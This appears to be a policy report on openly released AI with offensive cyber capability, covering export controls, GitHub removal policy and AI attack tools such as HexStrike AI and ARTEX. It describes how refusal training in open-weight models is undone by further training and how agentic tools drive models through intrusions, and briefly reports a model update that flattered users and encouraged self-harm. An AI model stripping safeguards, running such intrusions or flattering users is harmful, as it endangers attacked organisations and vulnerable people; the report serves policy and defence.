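# Open release of AI with offensive cyber capabilities: policy responses and how to engage developers, software vendors and governments

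## What is being released and who can act on it

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or break into computer networks. Security specialists, criminals and intelligence services have long had it. AI models now have some of it too, and are gaining more. Some companies publish the models they train for anyone to download and run, while others offer access only through a service they control. Once a model with this capability is public, a hospital can use it to find flaws in its own systems, but so can a ransomware gang that wants to break into them. Governments, companies and researchers have responded by restricting or delaying such releases, testing models beforehand, or fixing software before attackers can use AI to find its flaws.

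In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the strongest closed models on cyber tasks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A capability that first appears in a closed model may therefore soon appear in a downloadable one.

### Weights, attack tools and exploits

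A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, arranges access to models on a scale. At one end, only the developer can use the model. Further along, outsiders can use it through a chat application or send it requests from their own programs. At the next level, anyone can download the weights, and beyond that, the developer also releases the training data and code. People often call a downloadable model "open source", but most such releases leave out the data and training code, so "open-weight" is more accurate. A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's own service.

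The same model weights can be used to draft a letter or to look for mistakes in a program. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware and some expertise, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. But they add that one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which can then be downloaded by people who could not have removed the safeguards themselves.

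An attack tool is software that connects a model to hacking programs, such as network scanners, and directs the model through a task. It usually contains no weights. The user supplies an open or closed model, so the tool can become more capable when a better model comes out, even if its code doesn't change. The software around the model also matters a good deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders who built such software reportedly got greater cyber capabilities out of some models than pre-release testing had measured.

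An exploit is much narrower. It is working code that uses one vulnerability, a flaw that breaks a product's security. The software vendor, the company or group that maintains the product, can fix the flaw by issuing a patch. The exploit then stops working on every machine whose owner installs the patch, but keeps working on the rest.

Which measures work depends on what is released. A patch stops one exploit, but people can still use the model to find other flaws. A rule about publishing weights does not cover an attack tool that runs on a closed model.

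### Why each step of an attack also serves defenders

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into seven steps and lists the tasks of defence alongside them: testing one's own systems, detecting attacks, working out what went wrong, and writing and installing fixes. Four of the steps are enough to show how attack and defence overlap.

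Attackers and software vendors both search for flaws, and vendors try to fix them before attackers can use them. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, and the contest also uncovered real ones.

Next the attacker builds an exploit. Defenders also need a working exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is dangerous, help the vendor decide what to repair first, and test the finished patch.

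Breaking in is the third step. Companies hire penetration testers to do this to their own systems and report how they did it.

Once inside, an intruder collects passwords, gains higher privileges and moves from machine to machine toward something valuable. Hired testers do the same to learn whether anyone notices. AISI measures how well models do this on simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, so a model that scores well might not succeed against a well-guarded company.

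A security tester differs from a criminal in having permission, and a request to a model seldom proves that the sender has it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that looking for vulnerabilities with a closed model is not necessarily misuse, which makes it hard for the provider to tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. The same difficulty arises in training, where *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says it is still an open question whether a developer can remove offensive hacking skill from a model without also removing defensive skill.

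Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a shared capability is also unsettled. Defenders have to worry about every flaw while an attacker needs only one, but defenders have better access to their own systems. Guo and colleagues expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, and thought a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

### Safeguards before and after publication

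Most safeguards on a closed model depend on every request passing through computers that its developer controls. The developer can check who its customers are, screen requests and answers with automatic filters, watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, and change or withdraw the model. These safeguards can still fail. Some closed services let customers train a model further on their own data, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its safety training. Thieves might also steal the weights.

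Once a model's weights are published, users can run it without going through the developer. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) sorts the remaining safeguards into a few groups by where they are applied.

Some developers release content filters with the weights. Anyone running the model can switch these off, though they still prevent accidents and give honest companies something to build on. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves, but a small amount of further training can undo it. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on cyber tasks in 2026, safeguards did little to hinder the testing.

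The most durable measure is for developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and a later user has nothing to reactivate. In research by AISI, the non-profit group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this resisted deliberate tampering more than ten times as well as defences added after training. It is doubtful how far this result carries over to hacking, because the clearest successes that Casper and colleagues describe concern biology. Much of the danger there lies in specialised knowledge, whereas hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user gives it later.

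Publishing a model is irreversible because other people then hold copies of it. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, the company could have published a better version and asked people to switch. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which slows its spread and stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can still run it and share it.

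A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them. This permanence is part of the appeal for users, who get a model that no provider can alter or take away and that never sends their data elsewhere. A developer can also release a model in stages, first giving it to vetted organisations, then offering it to the public through a monitored service, and only then deciding whether to release the weights.

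### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over releases is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it: naming the threat and the likely attackers, describing the risk that exists without the model, describing the defences already in place, presenting evidence of added risk, estimating how easily defenders could adapt, and stating the assumptions made. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses the added risk as the difference between the risk when attackers make full use of AI and the risk when they make no significant use of it. For a single release, the second figure would instead be the risk when attackers have everything available except that release.

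An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose that criminals using older tools break into 1,000 small firms a year, and that a freely available model of a certain strength would raise the figure to 1,300.

- If no equivalent exists when a developer publishes the model, the count goes from 1,000 to 1,300. The marginal risk is 300 break-ins a year.
- If an equivalent model is already available for download, the count stands at 1,300 before the release. The newcomer is perhaps a little cheaper to run and brings it to 1,310. The marginal risk is 10.

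The weights and the scores on any capability test are identical in both cases. If the only equivalent is a closed model, the baseline depends on how well its provider blocks criminals. It stays close to 1,000 if the provider stops nearly all of them, and is near 1,300 if the provider stops few.

Developers do consider whether a release would add material risk to what other open-weight models already pose. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked this before releasing its open-weight model Inkling in 2026. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, ran them on cyber and weapons-related tests, and brought in outside testers. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, largely because models at least as strong in these areas were already available for download.

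The method can miss risk that accumulates across developers. In the invented example, if thirty developers each add 10 break-ins, together they add 300, though each could truthfully call its own contribution small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes agreeing on a baseline as often difficult. Findings also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models for automated vulnerability detection to be low compared with long-established tools such as Metasploit, a free framework for penetration testing. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose, but they expected their judgement to change as models improved.

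Even a sound estimate does not settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not provide a way to weigh a release's added benefits against its added risks.

### Who can act, and by what power

Power over a release lies with several parties, and most of it is strongest before the weights are public.

| Actor | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Decide whether, when and in what form to release; test the model and build in safeguards | Cannot recall copies or see how people use them |
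| Hosting platform, such as GitHub or Hugging Face | Remove models and attack tools, set terms of use, check who downloads | Copies survive elsewhere, and altered versions often reappear without the original restrictions |
| Software vendor | Patch the flaws that a model or researcher finds | Depends on customers to install the patch; has no say over the model |
| Evaluator, such as AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Measure what a model can do and inform those who decide | Testing alone does not stop a release |
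| Regulator | Enforce legal duties and penalise breaches | Acts within its mandate and territory |
| Legislature | Create those duties and give regulators their powers | Moves slowly; its laws are hard to enforce abroad |
| Export authority | Require a licence before a technology goes to foreign persons or countries | Has little left to license once a file is public worldwide |

The developer has the largest role, but it largely ends when the model is published. Tse and colleagues think the main remaining ways to intervene after that are through the distribution platforms and the companies that build the model into products. Evaluators can inform the decisions of others. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI's findings as feeding into policy and helping companies decide what to deploy. Legislatures in the European Union and California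 have imposed duties on developers, though Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and left the technical measures to the companies. It is still unsettled who is responsible when a stranger modifies a published model and does harm with it.

Software vendors differ from the other actors in that their work matters as much after a model's release as before it. Coordinated disclosure is the established way to involve a vendor when someone finds a single flaw. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes the details only after a patch is out or an agreed deadline has passed. The delay keeps the details from attackers while there is no fix, and the deadline keeps the vendor from ignoring the report. Companies often publish their terms in advance. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for instance, explains how to report a flaw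 in the company's systems, what the reporter can expect in return, and when the company will treat the research as authorised. Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to fix the flaw, and nobody can patch the copies of a model that other people hold. Developers who borrow the idea for models therefore apply it before release, letting defenders use a capable model first so that vendors have time to fix the flaws it finds in private.

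## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

Governments first tried to jointly control offensive software in 2013, years before AI models could write working exploits. They used export controls, which require a license to send technology to foreign persons or countries. Their main target was commercial spyware, which customers plant on a phone or computer to read the owner's messages and, in some cases, take control of the device.

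The push for controls followed the Arab Spring of 2011, when it emerged that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments that spied on dissidents. Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment for the Libyan government that activists said had enabled torture (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Privacy International and other campaign groups pressed the British government to use its existing laws against such sales. Britain and France then took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

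The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time and 42 today, that has kept common lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military applications) since 1996. The members include the United States, Russia and almost all of the European Union, but not China. Every member has to agree to any change in the lists. The lists have no legal force of their own, so each government writes them into national law and decides which licences to grant.

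### What the 2013 entry covered

In December 2013 Wassenaar members added entries on "intrusion software" to the dual-use list, along with one on systems for monitoring internet traffic. To meet the definition of intrusion software, software must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protections such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the machine. It must also extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program executes instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and copy-protection software.

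The members did not control intrusion software itself. Exporters needed a licence for what surrounds it:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- software for developing or producing such systems;
- technology required to develop intrusion software, which can mean technical information as well as code.

A spyware company's product fits the first item. The customer, perhaps a police force, gets a console that builds the spyware, sends it to a target's phone and collects the data that comes back. But the 2013 text defined intrusion software only by what the code does, with no test of permission or purpose. A hired penetration tester's exploit therefore met the definition just as a criminal's did, because both defeat protections and execute outside instructions.

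### The US draft of May 2015

The EU had added the entry to its own control list by 2015. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, published a draft rule in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. BIS wrote that the controls covered network penetration testing products, and that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices".

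BIS planned to look favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to those companies' contractual partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case. It would presume refusal for anything containing or supporting a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the vendor has not yet fixed. Almost none of the usual licence exceptions would apply. BIS acknowledged it did not know what impact the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm "legitimate vulnerability research".

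The consultation drew 264 comments. As Hinck reports, the security companies Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition also covered legitimate products, such as security software that hooks into a system and modifies its code. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) lists other products the industry worried about, including auto-updating antivirus programs. The control on technology was the bigger problem for researchers, who could have needed a licence to send an exploit abroad or even share it with a foreign national. BIS tried to reassure them by answering 32 frequently asked questions, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that the answers created more confusion than clarity.

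The researchers had a strong case, since BIS had named vulnerability research as controlled technology. BIS expected to issue broad licences for certain users and destinations, which might have helped a large company with regular foreign partners but would have done little for an independent researcher who reports to a different vendor each time. Human rights and internet freedom groups joined industry in opposing the draft, although campaigners had earlier called for controls.

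### From withdrawal to the rule of October 2021

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in response to the comments. After further criticism, including a rebuke from the House oversight committee, it met with other agencies to revise the US approach. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote to industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would try to have them removed. Removing them required the consent of the other 40 members. In December 2016 US negotiators, now with security experts on their team, failed to win agreement even on narrower wording, but they had more success a year later.

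The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records new notes to the entries on software and technology. The most important exempted "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting and analysing flaws) and "cyber incident response" (exchanging information to resolve a security incident) from the technology controls. Another note exempted updates that a system's owner has authorised. The main software entry had covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the members narrowed it to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software. They did not change the broad definition of intrusion software, and governments kept the right to check that anyone using the exemptions qualified.

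The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took almost four more years to publish a new US rule. *Information Security Controls* (2021) established a control on these items and a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send them to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception has carve-outs and does not apply to users in certain countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items*). The rule came into force on 7 March 2022 after a delay (Mohawk Global), and BIS issued a final version that May in response to further comments (KPMG, *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items*, 2022).

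### One vulnerability report under both rules

Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's router. She writes a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates the flaw by escaping the router's sandbox and running a harmless command. She wants to email the program and an explanation to the company so it can prepare a patch. Her program defeats a protection and runs instructions supplied from outside, so it meets the definition of intrusion software.

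Under the 2015 draft, the explanation would have counted as technology for developing intrusion software. By Hinck's account, the same control would have covered the proof of concept. The sender would have had to apply to BIS before sending the email, describe what the code did, and state whether it had zero-day capability. BIS could also have demanded the source code. It estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to complete, not counting the wait for a decision.

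She would have had a poor chance of getting a licence. Germany was among the friendly countries, but the favourable treatment applied to companies with a contract with a US firm, and a stranger reporting a flaw has no such contract. Because the German company had not yet fixed the flaw, her proof of concept was also a zero-day exploit, for which BIS would have presumed refusal. On a plain reading, the draft rule placed its strictest controls on reports of unfixed flaws, which were the reports vendors most needed.

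Under the final rule she can send the email without a licence. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) explains that the exemption covers communication with those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", which includes the router company. To send a larger testing tool that controls the exploit, she would have to check whether the tool is on the control list and whether ACE covers that customer and country. If she sold the proof of concept to a foreign broker who resells exploits, she could not rely on the disclosure exemption, because the broker has no part in fixing the router. The 2017 negotiators had made the licence requirement for the same code depend partly on who receives it and why.

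### Why published software falls outside the controls

She could also have posted the exploit on a public website. US export rules generally do not apply to software and information that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, and the Wassenaar lists have a similar exemption for software in the public domain.

The exemption follows from how licensing works. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that a licence application has to name the purchaser, the end-user and the intended use. Officials then decide whether that recipient is acceptable. A public download has no specific recipient for them to assess, and once the file is available everywhere, refusing one buyer a copy does not stop that buyer from getting it.

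Under the 2015 draft, the exemption for published software would have let a researcher publish an exploit to everyone, including criminals, without a licence, while a researcher who told only the vendor might have needed one. The 2017 changes removed most of this incentive to publish rather than report privately, but the exemption remains. It ordinarily covers a free attack tool on a code-sharing site, and the same reasoning extends to the weights of an open-weight model. Export controls are more effective on products that a company keeps closed, such as the two Anthropic models that the US government restricted in June 2026.

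### What the objections achieved, and what the delay cost

The objectors stopped a rule that would have obstructed ordinary security work, and they helped change a text that 41 governments had agreed to. They did so by giving specific examples of the products and exchanges that the wording would cover, information that BIS lacked and had asked for. Technical experts then took part in the negotiations.

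They did not get everything they wanted. Bromley and Maletta point out that the new notes do not explicitly exclude penetration testing tools or exploits, and see signs that some governments use the controls to regulate advanced versions of both. The US exception is also hard to use. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called it "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. A small company may therefore need a lawyer to determine whether it needs a licence.

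The US rule took effect more than eight years after the Wassenaar agreement and nearly seven years after the rule's first draft. Much of that time was spent correcting wording that the members had already adopted, and the corrections required unanimous consent. Technical experts joined the US team for the 2016 talks, three years after the members had agreed on the text. Consulting them before 2013 might have avoided much of the dispute.

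But the delay probably did little to help spyware sellers. Of the 43 spyware makers that Bromley and Maletta identified in 2025, only one was in the United States. Older US encryption controls also covered many of the products in the draft.

### Did the controls limit the spyware trade?

European licensing figures suggest that the controls had some effect. Bromley and Maletta report that EU governments issued between 7 and 25 licences a year under the intrusion software entry from 2015 to 2021. For 2017, they also found the number of refusals under this entry, which was 13, compared with 16 licences granted. But some of these applications may have been for testing tools or exploits, so the figures are a poor guide to how much spyware was sold or stopped.

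Some companies moved their spyware trade to offices in countries outside the arrangement, as FinFisher, which makes FinSpy, reportedly did, while others stayed and complied. Relocation doesn't explain most of the remaining trade, because 58% of the 43 spyware makers were in India, Israel and Italy, whose governments can refuse a licence if they choose to. India and Italy are members of the arrangement, and Israel applies the arrangement's dual-use list without being a member.

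The licensing decision is often the weak point. Bromley and Maletta cite Greece, whose government admitted licensing the export of the spyware Predator to Madagascar. Wassenaar guidance recommends that states consider human rights when exporting conventional weapons, but does not recommend this for dual-use goods. Some export laws may not cover spyware offered as a cloud service, which the customer never downloads. Sellers can also break into a target's accounts for a fee without sending any controlled software across a border. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies another gap in the opaque dealings of brokers and resellers, who connect makers with buyers.

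Measures against named companies seem to have had more effect. In November 2021 the United States put the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, so anyone exporting controlled US goods to them needs a licence. It added companies of the Intellexa and Cytrox groups in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions on people and firms linked to Intellexa in 2024. Bromley and Maletta write that such measures are widely credited with significantly affecting the companies, helped by coordination with other policies.

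The trade has nevertheless continued. In October 2026 Apple sent spyware warnings to victims in 99 countries (Starks, 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*). The trade might have been larger without the controls, but no one has measured by how much.

### The Pall Mall Process

France and the United Kingdom opened another route in 2024 with the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on commercial hacking tools and services. It covers spyware, hackers for hire, and the trade in vulnerabilities and exploits. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is "voluntary and non-binding". Its supporters commit themselves, among other things, to using export controls against irresponsible use, and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, offers them guidance on how to do it. By July 2026, 27 countries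 had signed the code, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

On 11 November 2026, 14 governments adopted guidelines for the commercial hacking industry. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. The guidelines carry no penalties, so the pressure to comply has to come from governments that buy the tools and license their export. That pressure can reach only businesses that have customers to vet. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that the United States backed the guidelines, while human rights groups said they fell short.

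Israel and India, which host many of the spyware makers, were not taking part in the process as of July 2026. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights, told Panagiotopoulos that the process anticipates and encourages further use of spyware instead of restraining it. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs credits the process with starting new debates inside governments, but she doubts that states which consider these tools important to their security will accept a way of holding them to account.

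*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, from the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, found little evidence that signatories had changed their behaviour. It noted that spyware companies still had a presence or technical infrastructure in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. The companies' presence alone is weak evidence of failure, since neither the code nor the guidelines bans the trade.

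## Openly published AI attack tools: HexStrike AI and Villager

An author who gives away an attack tool has no customers to vet and ordinarily needs no export licence. Two such tools appeared in July 2025. HexStrike AI was released on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, and Villager on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers install Python software. Both connect an existing AI model to long-established hacking programs.

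### Who published them, and for what purpose

Muhammad Osama, a security researcher who now leads work on automated penetration testing at Lyrie.ai, wrote HexStrike AI. He says it lets AI agents built on models such as Claude and GPT run more than 150 security tools on their own. He lists its purposes as penetration testing, security research and bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay for reported flaws.

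GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. HexStrike AI had 76 stars and 17 forks in mid-August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. It had 6,161 stars and 1,390 forks by January 2026, and about 10,900 stars and 2,300 forks by August 2026. These figures indicate interest in the tool but don't measure how many people run it.

Villager came from Cyberspike, a China-based group that presented it as a product for red teams, who test an organisation's security by attacking it with its consent. Straiker's report *Cyberspike Villager* brought the tool to wider attention. It explains that Villager combines models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with Kali Linux, a free collection of security programs. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the person who uploaded Villager used to belong to a Chinese hacking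 competition team. Red Hot Cyber counted 10,030 downloads in the two months after the tool's release on 23 July.

### Forum talk and observed attacks

In September 2025 the security company Check Point warned that criminals had started using HexStrike AI. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) describes dark-web posts about using the tool against newly disclosed flaws, and attackers' claims that it saved them time. According to SC Media, the flaws were in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages traffic into company networks. Check Point also wrote that attackers were planting back doors. But iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that the evidence a Check Point director posted was screenshots of forum posts by "alleged threat actors", who may have been boasting.

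Some details of the warning were also doubtful. Check Point said the posts appeared within hours of the tool's release, but HexStrike AI had been public since at least mid-August, before Citrix disclosed the flaws. Check Point also said the tool had more than 150 AI agents, whereas Osama's figure of 150 refers to the security tools the agents can run. SC Media reported more than a dozen agents.

The evidence that Villager had been used in attacks was even weaker. Straiker saw a "realistic risk" that criminals would adopt it. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* reported that hackers were already using it in attacks and had downloaded it 10,000 times. A download count can't establish that, because it includes downloads by researchers, curious programmers and automated copying. Red Hot Cyber reports that another Cyberspike product contained AsyncRAT,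 a known program for secretly controlling other people's computers, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords. This is a reason to doubt Cyberspike's account of itself, but not evidence that anyone used Villager in an attack.

Check Point and Straiker both sell security products, so they gain from alarm about new threats. Their warnings could still be right, and the one about HexStrike AI soon had better support. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, was based partly on Google's investigations of real intrusions. According to SecurityBrief Asia's summary, attackers were using HexStrike AI and a similar tool, Strix, for reconnaissance and to probe for vulnerabilities. In one case, a China-linked group used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company. Google sells security services too, but it was describing activity it had observed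 rather than forum posts.

By late 2026 there was much stronger evidence of attacks with newer tools of the same kind. The best known is the free tool ARTEX. According to gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, the FBI traced campaigns with it back to at least August and listed targets in ten sectors, from healthcare to semiconductors. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, collected further findings:

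- The FBI found that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.
- The security company CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October.
- Palo Alto Networks, another security company, counted 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September by Chinese-speaking hackers using a tool called Cairn.

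Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that Microsoft researchers saw hackers use ARTEX to search GitHub for passwords and keys that programmers had left in their code. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attacks on targets in Japan that used a third tool, CyberStrikeAI. The Russian security company Kaspersky found the same tool in a campaign against the education sector in Africa and Latin America, in which the attackers took over entire networks.

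Most of these findings come from companies that have products to sell, and the organizations targeted were not necessarily breached. But the FBI and the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies, which sell no products, issued similar warnings. Together, the findings and warnings establish that attackers use freely published AI tools in real intrusions. The evidence on Villager is still little more than Straiker's prediction and the press reports that followed it.

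### The dispute over an Exchange exploit

GitHub's rule on such tools grew out of a dispute over one exploit. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four unpatched flaws to break into Exchange, its email server software. Microsoft issued patches, but other groups began using the flaws too, and intruders broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States, according to Vice. On 10 March the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub removed it within hours because attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

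Jang accepted the decision. He said he had wanted to push server owners to patch, and that the code he published would not run without changes. Three other researchers said the code worked after some adjustment.

Others in the field were angrier. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* quotes Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, who was appalled that Microsoft had removed a researcher's exploit code for a Microsoft product that had already been patched. Gridinsoft's *GitHub removed ProxyLogon exploit and has been criticized* reports that many researchers saw a double standard, because GitHub had left up comparable exploits for other companies' software. Malwarebytes (2021) had some sympathy for Microsoft, because tens of thousands of servers still lacked the patch.

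The removal probably did little to stop attackers. The exploit remained available on GitLab, a competing site, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). Malwarebytes says that the security firm Praetorian had already explained how researchers could work back from the patch to the flaw. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* complains that the removal also kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers went on breaking into servers, though the copies elsewhere weaken this complaint as much as GitHub's reason for acting.

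### GitHub's test for removal

In April 2021, GitHub asked for comments on a draft policy that would ban "actively harmful content" but welcome code "at rest" that supports research (Hanley, 2021, *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*). Researchers read parts of the draft as hostile to their work. In the final version, GitHub explicitly permits "dual-use" security tools and research on exploits, and assumes that people who post them mean well (GitHub, 2021, *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*). The Hacker News (2021) calls the change a direct result of the criticism over the Exchange exploit.

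GitHub's policy forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, for instance by delivering malware to victims or controlling compromised machines. GitHub reserves the right to step in over dual-use content only in rare cases, when abuse is very widespread and attackers are using GitHub itself to distribute the exploit or malware in an ongoing unlawful attack or malware campaign.

Even then, GitHub usually puts the content behind a login and removes it entirely only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, apply to the posting that attackers are exploiting, and aren't meant to clear other copies from the site. Owners can appeal. GitHub also recommends, but doesn't require, that owners label dangerous content and give a contact address for complaints.

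HexStrike AI is fairly safe from removal under this test. An attacker downloads the tool once and runs it from their own machine, and the victim's computer need not fetch anything from GitHub, so even a serious attack would not be enough to justify removal. On the same reading, Jang's exploit might have stayed up if the policy had existed in March 2021, unless attackers were using the GitHub copy to deliver it. The policy covers GitHub's role in carrying out an attack, not how much a tool helps the people who download it.

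HexStrike AI was still public on GitHub in August 2026. Villager was available from PyPI when Straiker reported on it in 2025, and it is unclear whether PyPI later removed it. GitHub's policy does not apply to PyPI, but GitHub makes an exception to that policy for a similar service, its own JavaScript package registry, npm. GitHub regards npm as a place for installing and running code, "and not for research". By that reasoning, an attack tool would be harder to justify on a package index than on a code-sharing site.

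In July 2026, GitHub introduced a three-day wait and PyPI a two-week lock to contain packages with hidden malware (Bada, 2026, *GitHub prend des mesures*). These measures protect people who install such packages unknowingly, but they do little about a tool whose users know what it is for.

Enforcement can also be slow where the rules are clear. Successful Software's *Github has not removed malicious imitation software after 3 weeks* (2026) describes how the owner of a small software business reported a fake version of his product to GitHub on 31 August 2026. A colleague's scan of the download set off many malware warnings, but the fake version was still up more than three weeks after the report. This is only one case, but deciding whether a penetration-testing tool has become mainly a criminal tool would take far more judgement.

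### What withdrawal achieves once copies exist

Two developers of newer tools withdrew them voluntarily in 2026. One of them, who uses the name Autumn-27, took ARTEX off GitHub in October. Autumn-27 wrote that the attacks were contrary to the tool's purpose, and that ARTEX would become closed-source and receive no further updates (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). Several people kept distributing copies on GitHub, and the title of a second article quotes one of them (Cox, 2026, *I’m not going to remove the repository*). In November, TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that researchers had found more than 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed to the internet, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools.

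The Chinese security company ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI in November, about two months after acquiring it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that users had forked the project more than 1,300 times by then, and that independent forks remained accessible. ThreatBook warned people to question the safety of these copies.

Withdrawing a tool ends official updates and makes it harder for casual users to find and trust. But a determined attacker can keep using an old copy and connect it to newer models.

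Removing a tool early would leave fewer copies in circulation. HexStrike AI had 17 forks in mid-August 2025 and about 2,300 a year later, so removing it in the first weeks would have been far more effective than removing it today. But at that point nobody had shown that criminals were using it. A platform that removed tools so early would have to act on a prediction of harm, and would also take down many tools that never cause any.

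When an attack tool runs on a closed model, the model's provider can still ban the account. But Amazon found that hackers had used ARTEX to steal other customers' access to AI models, then used the stolen accounts to run further attacks. Banning a stolen account first hurts the customer it was stolen from, and providers can't ban attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

### Who gains from a public attack tool

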